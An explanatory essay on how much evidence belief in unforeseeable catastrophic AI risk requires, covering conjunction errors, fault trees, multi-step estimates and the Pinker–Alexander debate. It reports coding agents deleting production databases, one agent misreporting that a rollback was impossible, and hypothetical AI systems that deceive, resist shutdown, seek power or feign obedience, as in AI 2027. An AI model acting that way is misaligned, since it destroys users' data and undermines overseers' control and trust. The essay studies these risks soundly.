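# How much evidence is needed to believe in catastrophic AI risk that cannot be foreseen in detail

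## The question and the concepts it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps people to cause, an event with mass deaths or comparable damage. Much of the debate about it concerns particular dangers, such as engineered pathogens or cyberattacks. Some people also make a broader claim about autonomous AI systems, which take sequences of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. They believe such a system could cause a catastrophe through some decision or software bug that nobody can describe in advance. Sceptics answer that nobody has shown a danger exists if nobody can describe it, and when a believer does offer a scenario, sceptics can usually find something wrong with it. The two sides disagree about AI and also about how much evidence, and what kind, a claim like this needs.

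Small failures of roughly this type have already happened. In July 2025 the founder of the company SaaStr reported that a coding agent on the Replit platform had deleted his application's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026 another coding agent, moving infrastructure for the online community DataTalks.Club, ran a teardown command against an out-of-date record of what existed, which deleted the production database and its automated backups. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) points out that in both cases instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data.

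Suppose a firm maintains servers for several hundred hospitals, water utilities and banks, and gives an agent administrator rights over all of them. An employee asks the agent to remove login credentials that are no longer in use. The agent treats any credential without a recent login as unused, so it also removes those that backup systems need only in an emergency. Nothing goes wrong for weeks, until a power failure forces many sites onto their backups at once. The backups cannot log in, the operators' attempts to restart one service bring down others, and at some point in these failures large numbers of people die.

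That last sentence is almost unavoidably vague, because filling in the details would mean describing the catastrophe in advance. A sceptic can also object to the earlier steps, arguing that hospitals have manual procedures and that a sensible firm would not grant such broad rights. The story makes the claim easier to picture but is not evidence for it.

### Possible, probable, worth acting on

Someone who says that AI could cause an unforeseen catastrophe may mean any of the following:

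- Such a catastrophe is possible.
- It has some stated probability, say 1% by 2050.
- It is likely enough to justify a given precaution, say a rule that a person must approve every change an agent makes to a hospital's systems.

Showing that an outcome is possible takes little evidence. One coherent route to it that contradicts nothing known about computers or hospitals is enough. Ruling it out is harder, because the sceptic has to exclude every route, not just the one proposed. But possibility alone is weak support for a conclusion. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, the philosopher Hansson (2005) calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws its conclusion from the bare fact that an action can lead to some result. People can make an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action can set off social conflicts that end in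 a war.

Hansson's remedy is to ask whether the same possibility applies equally to the alternatives, and to set it aside if it does. For example, a bug could lead to disaster in ordinary software too. An argument against autonomous AI systems in particular has to rest on something they add, such as the ability to change many systems before a person has checked the changes.

A coherent story is not enough to support a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, list three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a number: past observations of similar events, deduction from a trustworthy model, or the forecaster's own judgement. The number also needs a defined event and a period, since 1% a year and 1% a century are very different claims. Hansson uses a short dialogue to show why it isn't enough to say that a harm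 is possible. One speaker warns that cigarettes can kill you, and the other replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. That reply no longer works once the first speaker says that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking.

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the probability of harm, how much the precaution would help, and what we would give up by taking it. Sometimes a precaution is justified with almost no evidence that harm is probable. In another of Hansson's examples, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but he should still put it down, because he loses nothing by doing so. It is also merely possible that drug-carrying nanodevices would turn out to be toxic after years of use, but this is a much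 weaker argument for stopping research on them, because stopping could deprive patients of a better treatment.

Someone can therefore consistently say that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe and that a cheap precaution is justified anyway. Someone else can accept that the danger is real and still oppose a ban. Regulators also have to separate what to believe from what to do in more ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) describes a new substance for which toxicity tests are inconclusive. The results are too weak for a textbook to state as fact that the substance is toxic, but they may be strong enough to justify protective measures.

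### Credence, base rates and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an author who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident of surviving until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Someone with a 2% credence in an event is as confident of it as they would be of drawing the one marked ball at random from an urn of fifty. People can have credences about events that have never happened, but having such a credence does not make it trustworthy.

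Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that firms will give agents administrator rights over critical systems, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe if they do. If the catastrophe cannot happen without those rights, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%. A second person might agree about the 2% but think there is only a 5% chance that firms will grant those rights, which gives 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten only because they disagree about what firms will do.

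A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and the set of comparable cases is the reference class. If 30 of 1,000 drivers in a city had an accident last year, the base rate is 3%, and an insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car. For AI agents, failures are easier to count than deployments. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, of which 92 were safety failures with no attacker. They warn that the registry has no count of all agent deployments, so it cannot yield a failure rate. Ninety-two failures would be alarming in ten thousand runs but remarkably few in ten billion, though the registry would also have missed many that nobody disclosed.

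Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 deaths. Many disciplines use "risk" to mean this product, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while other speakers use it to mean the unwanted event, its cause or its probability. So two people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether "the risk is small", because one means the 0.1% probability and the other means the 1,000 expected deaths.

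A known weakness of expected loss is that a tiny probability can dominate every decision if the imagined loss is large enough. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests minimum requirements that such a calculation should meet before it sways anyone. These include being confident in a lower bound on the probability and searching for rival hypotheses with an equal or higher expected loss.

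The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose that, given the evidence, a reasonable person could put the probability of catastrophe anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, and that a certain precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 1% (its action threshold). With the same evidence, the precaution goes ahead if the burden lies on those who want to deploy the system without it, but not if the burden lies on those who want the precaution.

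### Foreseeable in kind and in detail

Safety engineers are used to predicting harm without predicting how it will come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of a process that uses flammable materials. The operators can isolate every source of ignition they can think of and install extinguishers, but an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. The fire is foreseeable in kind, because people can anticipate the type of harm, but not in detail, because nobody can describe the sequence that will lead to it. This is the main reason engineers would rather replace the material than rely on such precautions.

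Agent failures show a similar pattern on a small scale. After the Replit incident, anyone could have predicted that another agent would delete another production database, but hardly anyone would have predicted the out-of-date file. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or show that they will not occur.

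So a missing sequence of events is not a decisive objection by itself. But the chemistry of the material and a long record of fires support the prediction of a fire. There is now also a record of agents destroying data. There is no record of an agent's error killing people on a mass scale, so that prediction needs some argument for why the damage would spread that far and why nothing would stop it on the way. The breadth of the predicted "kind" also matters. Operators can use a prediction of fire to decide where to put extinguishers, but they can't act on a prediction of "something terrible". There are also unknown unknowns, which are possibilities that nobody has thought of even as a type.

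### Accidents and wrong goals

The hospital example is an accident, but most writing about AI and human extinction is about AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates this pathway from accidents and misuse, and describes it as the more prominent concern in the literature.

Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which a system learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It could still navigate the game, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The worry is that a much more capable system with the same defect might give false information, hide what it was doing or resist shutdown in order to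 keep pursuing its goal.

Safeguards that hold against a blunder may not hold against a persistent system that searches for ways around them. The last copy of the DataTalks.Club database survived because the agent could not reach it, but it also helped that nothing in the agent's task gave it a reason to look for more copies. Records of blunders can show how often agents go wrong and how far the damage spreads, but they provide little evidence about whether a system would keep going while people tried to stop it. Conversely, a sceptic who has answered the case for a rogue superintelligence still has to address blunders such as the deleted credentials.

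The size of the outcome also needs a careful definition. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. An accident that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe but far from an existential one, so an argument good enough to establish the risk of such an accident may be far too weak to establish an existential risk.

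### The dilemma

The most direct evidence that an autonomous AI system can cause an unprecedented catastrophe would be such a catastrophe, so anyone who insists on that evidence must wait until one happens. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms without precedent. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

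But if we drop the demand for this kind of evidence, it is hard to tell a real danger from an imagined one. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but add that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. Precautions also burden people, who can reasonably ask for a justification. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the strict view that scholars should give near-term catastrophe from superintelligence a low probability until there is concrete, replicable evidence of the required capabilities and failure modes.

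On its own, each side's best argument leads to wrong conclusions in other cases. "By the time we know, it will be too late" is just as true of the aliens, so it can't explain why AI deserves particular concern. And people who accepted only direct evidence would have dismissed every first-of-its-kind disaster until it happened. Bengio and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem as the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

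An uneventful record is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how likely that record would be if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 10% that a class of agents is dangerous, and no catastrophe has happened so far. If a dangerous class had only a 20% chance of causing no catastrophe by now, the credence should fall to about 2%. But if the danger would appear only once such agents run hospitals and power grids, even a dangerous class might have had a 95% chance of a quiet record, and the credence should fall only to about 9.5%. Two people can therefore look at the same record, do the arithmetic correctly, and reach very different conclusions.

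*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break down arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast interviews, is consistent with this. On existential risk, statements of present fact made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. The paper describes the underlying disagreement as whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, or a process whose failures go beyond what humans can foresee. New facts about present systems can narrow that disagreement mainly where the two sides would have made different predictions about them.

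## What a detailed scenario adds to an argument, and what refuting it removes

The best-known attempt to describe an AI catastrophe step by step is *AI 2027*, a story that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research. Each generation is more capable and harder to supervise than the last, until one, Agent-4, works against its makers while appearing to obey them.

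The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, disputes the story's "race" ending. In that ending, a superintelligent successor cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe its goals are safe. It covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which silently infect almost everyone. A chemical spray then triggers them, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, adds from the same passage that robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival.

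### Why details make a story less probable

The conjunction rule says that two things happening together is never more likely than either one happening, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last factor is at most 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system kills nearly everyone by 2035. If it does, they think there is a 20% chance that it uses biological weapons, and if it uses those, a 10% chance that a chemical spray triggers them. The scenario with the spray then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Adding the brain scans lowers it further. If a biologist convinces this person that the spray could not work, the 0.1% disappears but almost all of the 5% remains.

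People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and reported a series of experiments on it in 1983. In one, they asked 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 congress about events in the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

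In a more famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics reply that some students probably took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That can't explain the forecasters' answers, since each forecaster saw only one version. Wording does affect how often people make the error, though. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey question about heart attacks, 65% of people broke the rule when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men were affected. Counting cases helps people avoid the error, but it can't help them judge the risk of an AI system killing everyone, because there are no cases to count.

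So someone who reads *AI 2027* may think catastrophe more probable than someone who has only heard that AI might kill everyone does, without having learned anything that justifies the difference. But a reader who previously could not see how software might kill people on a large scale has learned of one possible way, and can reasonably become somewhat less confident that there is none.

A scenario can be useful even if it is very unlikely to come true. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a mainframe maker who forecast world demand for computing power. Even with a correct forecast, they would not have known whether people would want mainframes, laptops or game consoles. An AI scenario can similarly draw attention to a decision, such as whether to let AI systems run biology laboratories, that a probability alone would leave out.

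Details also give people something to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the newer scenario, says the earlier one reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. The newer scenario gave 2027 as its writers' single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Wennerberg reports, the group expected AI to match the work of an AI company's researchers some time in 2027. This record gives some reason to trust Kokotajlo on the pace of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence for the newer scenario's ending, because none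 of it tests a forecast about AI systems turning on people.

### Why people underestimate what is missing from a list

Believers may give a vivid story too much weight, but sceptics who reject one story can make the opposite mistake. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that will not start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus a branch for "all other problems". When asked what share of failures belonged to each branch, people who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems".

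Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the first group's answers, that branch's share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. People may have assigned some of the missing failures to similar branches, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. They may also have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Either habit would also keep someone from noticing what is missing from a short list of AI dangers, and such a list may well be incomplete.

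In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain both errors. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Naming the parts of an event in a description usually increases its support, because doing so reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid.

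In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated the probability that a random person who had died in the United States in the previous year had died of natural causes. Their average estimate was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and "other" separately.

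Suppose that, for some reader, "an unforeseen AI accident kills a million people" has a support of 1 and "no such accident happens" has a support of 19. The judged probability of the accident is 1/20, or 5%. If a writer splits the accident into failures in hospitals, in power grids and elsewhere, and each has a support of 1, the judged probability rises to 3/22, or nearly 14%, even though the reader has learned nothing about hospitals or power grids. The 5% may still have been wrong, because the shorter description may have led the reader to forget something.

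Naming examples can also make an event seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease less likely when the question mentioned unusual examples, such as cirrhosis, than when it mentioned none. Introducing AI risk with an outlandish story may have the same effect. Pinker's first example of a "preposterous" scenario in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) is an AI system that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. A reader who sees this example first may judge every other danger by it.

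### How much a refutation should change

Suppose someone's total probability of an AI catastrophe is p, and one particular scenario accounts for q of it. If an argument shows that this scenario cannot happen, the new probability is

(p − q) / (1 − q).

The numerator is the risk from everything else. We divide by 1 − q because the remaining possibilities, good and bad, must now add up to 100%. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1% probability each give a total risk of 10%. Refuting one lowers the total to 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. If the refuted scenario had instead accounted for eight of the ten percentage points, the total would fall to about 2.2%.

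So a believer who calls a scenario "just an example" is claiming that q is small, and has to say where the rest of p comes from. It may come from other scenarios or from a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list". A believer who turns out to have had no other reason for concern was wrong to call the scenario just an example.

A refutation lowers the total probability much more if its reason also applies to the other scenarios. Suppose all ten require an AI system to keep itself running without human help, and someone's credence that this is achievable falls from 50% to 5%. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 10% to 1%, without the critic having to examine each scenario.

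A failed example can also be evidence about the person who chose it. Suppose a believer's list of scenarios is equally likely to be careful work, in which case the total risk is 18%, or careless work, in which case it is 2%. The estimated risk is then 10%. A critic picks one scenario and finds an elementary mistake, which had a 20% chance of appearing if the list was careful and an 80% chance if it was careless. The probability that the list is careful falls from 50% to 20%, and the estimated risk falls from 10% to about 5%. Sceptics therefore have good reason to keep testing examples, especially the ones believers consider their best, though a mistake by the least careful advocate a critic could find is a poor reason to dismiss the danger.

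### Pinker and Alexander

Alexander and Pinker argued about AI in a series of open letters and essays in late 2026. Pinker's best argument applies to many scenarios at once. He says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). Pinker instead thinks of any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

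The "race" ending requires weapons that silently infect almost everyone and then kill on command. However clever a system is, it could hardly be sure they would work without tests, which take time and which people might notice. This is a serious difficulty for the scenario, and the same objection applies to any plot that has to work the first time.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right theory of intelligence. He says progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument for where. He notes that Pinker doubted further improvement in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Since then, models have gone from failing at simple sums to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Models' abilities have also tended to improve together, so the models best at translation are also the best at forecasting politics.

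That is a strong answer to anyone who expects AI to stop short of human ability, but it does not show how many experiments a very intelligent system would need before it could kill everyone. However, the system in *AI 2027* has already cured most diseases by the time it attacks, so people must have given it access to laboratories. Pinker's objection would be harder to answer if the system had to work in secret from the beginning.

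Their disagreement about physical resources is similar. According to Robbins's satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker regards the machines' reliance on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. Many scenarios fail together if Pinker is right, but if Alexander is right, the protection lasts only until it becomes profitable to let AI systems run the factories and power stations. This seems more useful to argue about than the chemical spray, since evidence about what firms delegate bears on it.

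Pinker's best argument does not apply to accidents such as the deleted hospital credentials, because the agent involved did not need secret experiments or its own supply of electricity. Alexander's best argument gives little reason to think such accidents are more likely, because a more intelligent agent might make fewer mistakes, though people might also trust it with more systems.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

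Pinker also criticizes the arguments for AI risk. In a passage that *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he says that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". The conjunction rule applies to assumptions as well as to plot details, so a long chain of assumptions can be improbable even if each sounds reasonable.

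The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already tried to deal with this by writing the assumptions down and multiplying their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he considered AI systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to gain power over people. He gave the following estimates for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

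- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth using: 40%.
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
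- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The estimates multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of the steps mentions a pathogen or a drone, so showing that a particular weapon wouldn't work barely affects the result. But if an argument against the third step lowered its estimate from 40% to 4%, the total would fall to about 0.5%.

The usual objection to multiplying probabilities like this is that the result is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, named this the "multiple stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and got about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. One reason the result can be too low is that a candidate who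 has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should go up. People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who says 70% gets 12%. Finally, the outcome may be possible without one of the steps, and the product leaves out those other routes.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* grants that enough stages and enough "faux modesty" can make almost any event look improbable. It adds that people also commit the conjunction fallacy, so they can err in either direction. The dispute is over an estimate, also discussed in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, that multiplies the probabilities of five steps to extinction: people build superintelligent AI (90%), ordinary training does not make it safe (30%), better methods do not either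 (30%), no near-disaster leads people to shut it down (40%), and it is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%). The product is 2.6%.

The estimates are conditional on the earlier steps, which answers part of Yudkowsky's criticism but doesn't show that they are accurate. One reader objected that ordinary training might produce AI systems that care about people enough to spare them but not enough to leave them in charge. Humanity would then survive but permanently lose control of its future, which many people would call an existential catastrophe. Unless the final outcome is defined clearly enough to settle whether such cases count, it is unclear what the product of the estimates measures.

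Froolow, a health economist, raised a different problem with Carlsmith's method. The probability of each step is itself uncertain, and one very low value can reduce the product more than any high value can raise it. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of 60%, so that the product is 4.7%. If one of them is really 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, whereas if it is really 100%, the product rises only to 7.8%.

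Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums about AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in Carlsmith's argument, without the 2070 deadline. He built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by randomly picking one person's answer for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5%. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6% as a central figure, using the geometric mean of the odds.

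It isn't clear that we should act on that figure. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. The ordinary average of Froolow's synthetic forecasts was about 9.6%. Building each forecast from different people's answers also treats the steps as unrelated, although someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others. When Froolow kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average was about 17%. His analysis is more useful for showing which steps to investigate. Much of the difference between his low-risk and high-risk worlds came from whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, so better evidence on that step would be especially valuable.

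### Asking how humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the problem around. They observe that when someone describes how AI could destroy humanity, the natural response is to call the story speculative. So they ask for stories in which humanity survives, and discuss four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
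- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. This estimate covers the next few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

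The estimated risk depends heavily on the chance given to each story. Someone who gives each story a 90% chance of success gets a risk of 0.01%, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. Their chances of failure differ by a factor of nine for each story, which compounds to a factor of 6,561 across all four. Cappelen and colleagues believe the risk is at least 5% because each story faces serious difficulties (a ban would need the whole world to agree, for example). To stay below 5%, a person who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75%.

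This is a useful test for a confident sceptic, who may have rejected every story of destruction without asking what survival would require. But the 50% figures are only illustrations, and the arithmetic is no evidence for them. The method can also produce the fault-tree error in reverse, because a reader who sees four ways to survive may forget the others. Cappelen and colleagues mention several, including repeated good luck and a stable conflict among hostile AI systems that keeps any of them from destroying humanity. They treat most of these as special or unlikely versions of the main four. If the other ways to survive together had a 50% chance of saving humanity after the four had failed, the 6.25% chance of destruction would fall to about 3%.

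In a published reply, the philosopher Vredenburgh gives a reason to think the calculated risk might be too low. The calculation assumes that one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. That makes sense if the danger is a single powerful agent, but harm can also build up as organisations connect more and more AI systems, until a small shock brings many of them down. Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis, in which no single bank sets out to wreck the economy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and that, if they do, there is still a 4% chance that weaker systems cause an existential catastrophe. That adds two percentage points, bringing the total to about 8%. The gap in the model is easier to see for lesser catastrophes, since an accident like the one with the hospital credentials could still happen even if scientific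 barriers held AI at its present level for ever.

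## When an outcome can be predicted without the path to it

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps and listing ways to survive both require describing how events might go. Some people who expect an AI catastrophe say such a description is unnecessary, because we often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. Their usual examples are losing a chess game to a much stronger player and an ice cube melting in hot water.

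### Chess, ice and lottery tickets

Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't say which moves it will make but can be almost certain of losing. That confidence comes from a long record of games. Chess organisations use such records to give players ratings, and in the widely used Elo system a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

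where d is how far that player's rating exceeds the opponent's. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Nobody needs to understand openings or endgames to use the formula, but it works only for games like the ones in the record. It would be no help in predicting a game that Stockfish started without its queen and rooks.

A tested theory, as well as past experience, tells us that the ice cube will melt. In almost all the ways the molecules in the glass could share their energy, the ice has melted. A simpler case shows how lopsided such counts can be. If 100 gas molecules move around a box at random, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. This assumes that each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, and physicists have tested assumptions of this kind for well over a century.

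Counting outcomes without such an assumption can produce badly wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky's early blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* retells a news interview with a man who planned to play a new Australian lottery. He put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Yudkowsky uses the word "antiprediction" for a forecast that sounds startling only because people misjudge the range of possible outcomes, as "you will almost certainly lose" would have sounded to this man.

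### Predicting a more capable agent

Yudkowsky has long argued that we can make similar predictions about agents more capable than ourselves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an explainer named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did, so its programmers had to give up predicting them, but they still knew it would try to win.

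Suppose you write down a probability for each move the chess program Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed.

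Predicting an outcome without the path to it requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is good at achieving it in the situation at hand. This reasoning can fail in very simple games, where a person may already know the best play. An agent may also be unpredictable in only one domain. Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

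In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can predict everything a smarter agent will do. He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

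At most, this shows that nobody can predict every decision unaided. A weak chess player can still predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, and a programmer can predict a program's output by running a copy. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests we could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems if we knew what they valued.

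Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake. But the lack of a guarantee is little evidence of how likely disaster is, because nobody can guarantee safety whether the risk is large or tiny. A 1% chance of disaster each year gives about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century, while a one-in-a-million chance each year gives about a 0.01% chance.

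### Why the outcome would be bad

A forecast of catastrophe needs a premise about the AI system's aims, because unpredictability alone doesn't support it. The premise could be that the system will aim at something people cannot survive, or that people would die in most of the outcomes it might aim at. A chess player who cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves expects to lose because the opponent is trying to win. A patient cannot predict a surgeon's movements either, and the surgeon knows far more about the operation, but the patient expects to wake up because the surgeon is trying to keep them alive.

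In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They separate predictions that are "hard calls", such as which weapon it would use, from those that are "easy calls". In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk lists their easy calls, including losing to Stockfish, losing the lottery and human extinction by superhuman AI. Quirk objects that their comparison of this last prediction to melting ice implies the confidence of a natural law. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

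Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers make an AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, a little at a time, until it does well on its training tasks, rather than by writing its motives by hand. They compare this with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out calories. Someone watching those ancestors would have struggled to predict that their descendants would love ice cream. Similarly, an AI system could learn preferences that fit its training and then satisfy them in unexpected ways once it had more options.

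They also argue that training a system to succeed is training it to want things. As a review in Lawfare explains, they would say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, so the word does not imply feelings. A system can satisfy almost any want more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. This idea, called instrumental convergence, would let us predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal. But a system could seek resources and still leave people alone. Companies seek money whatever they sell, and most do not kill people, partly because someone would stop them and partly because the people who run them have other values. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence, so whether it left them alone would depend largely on its other values.

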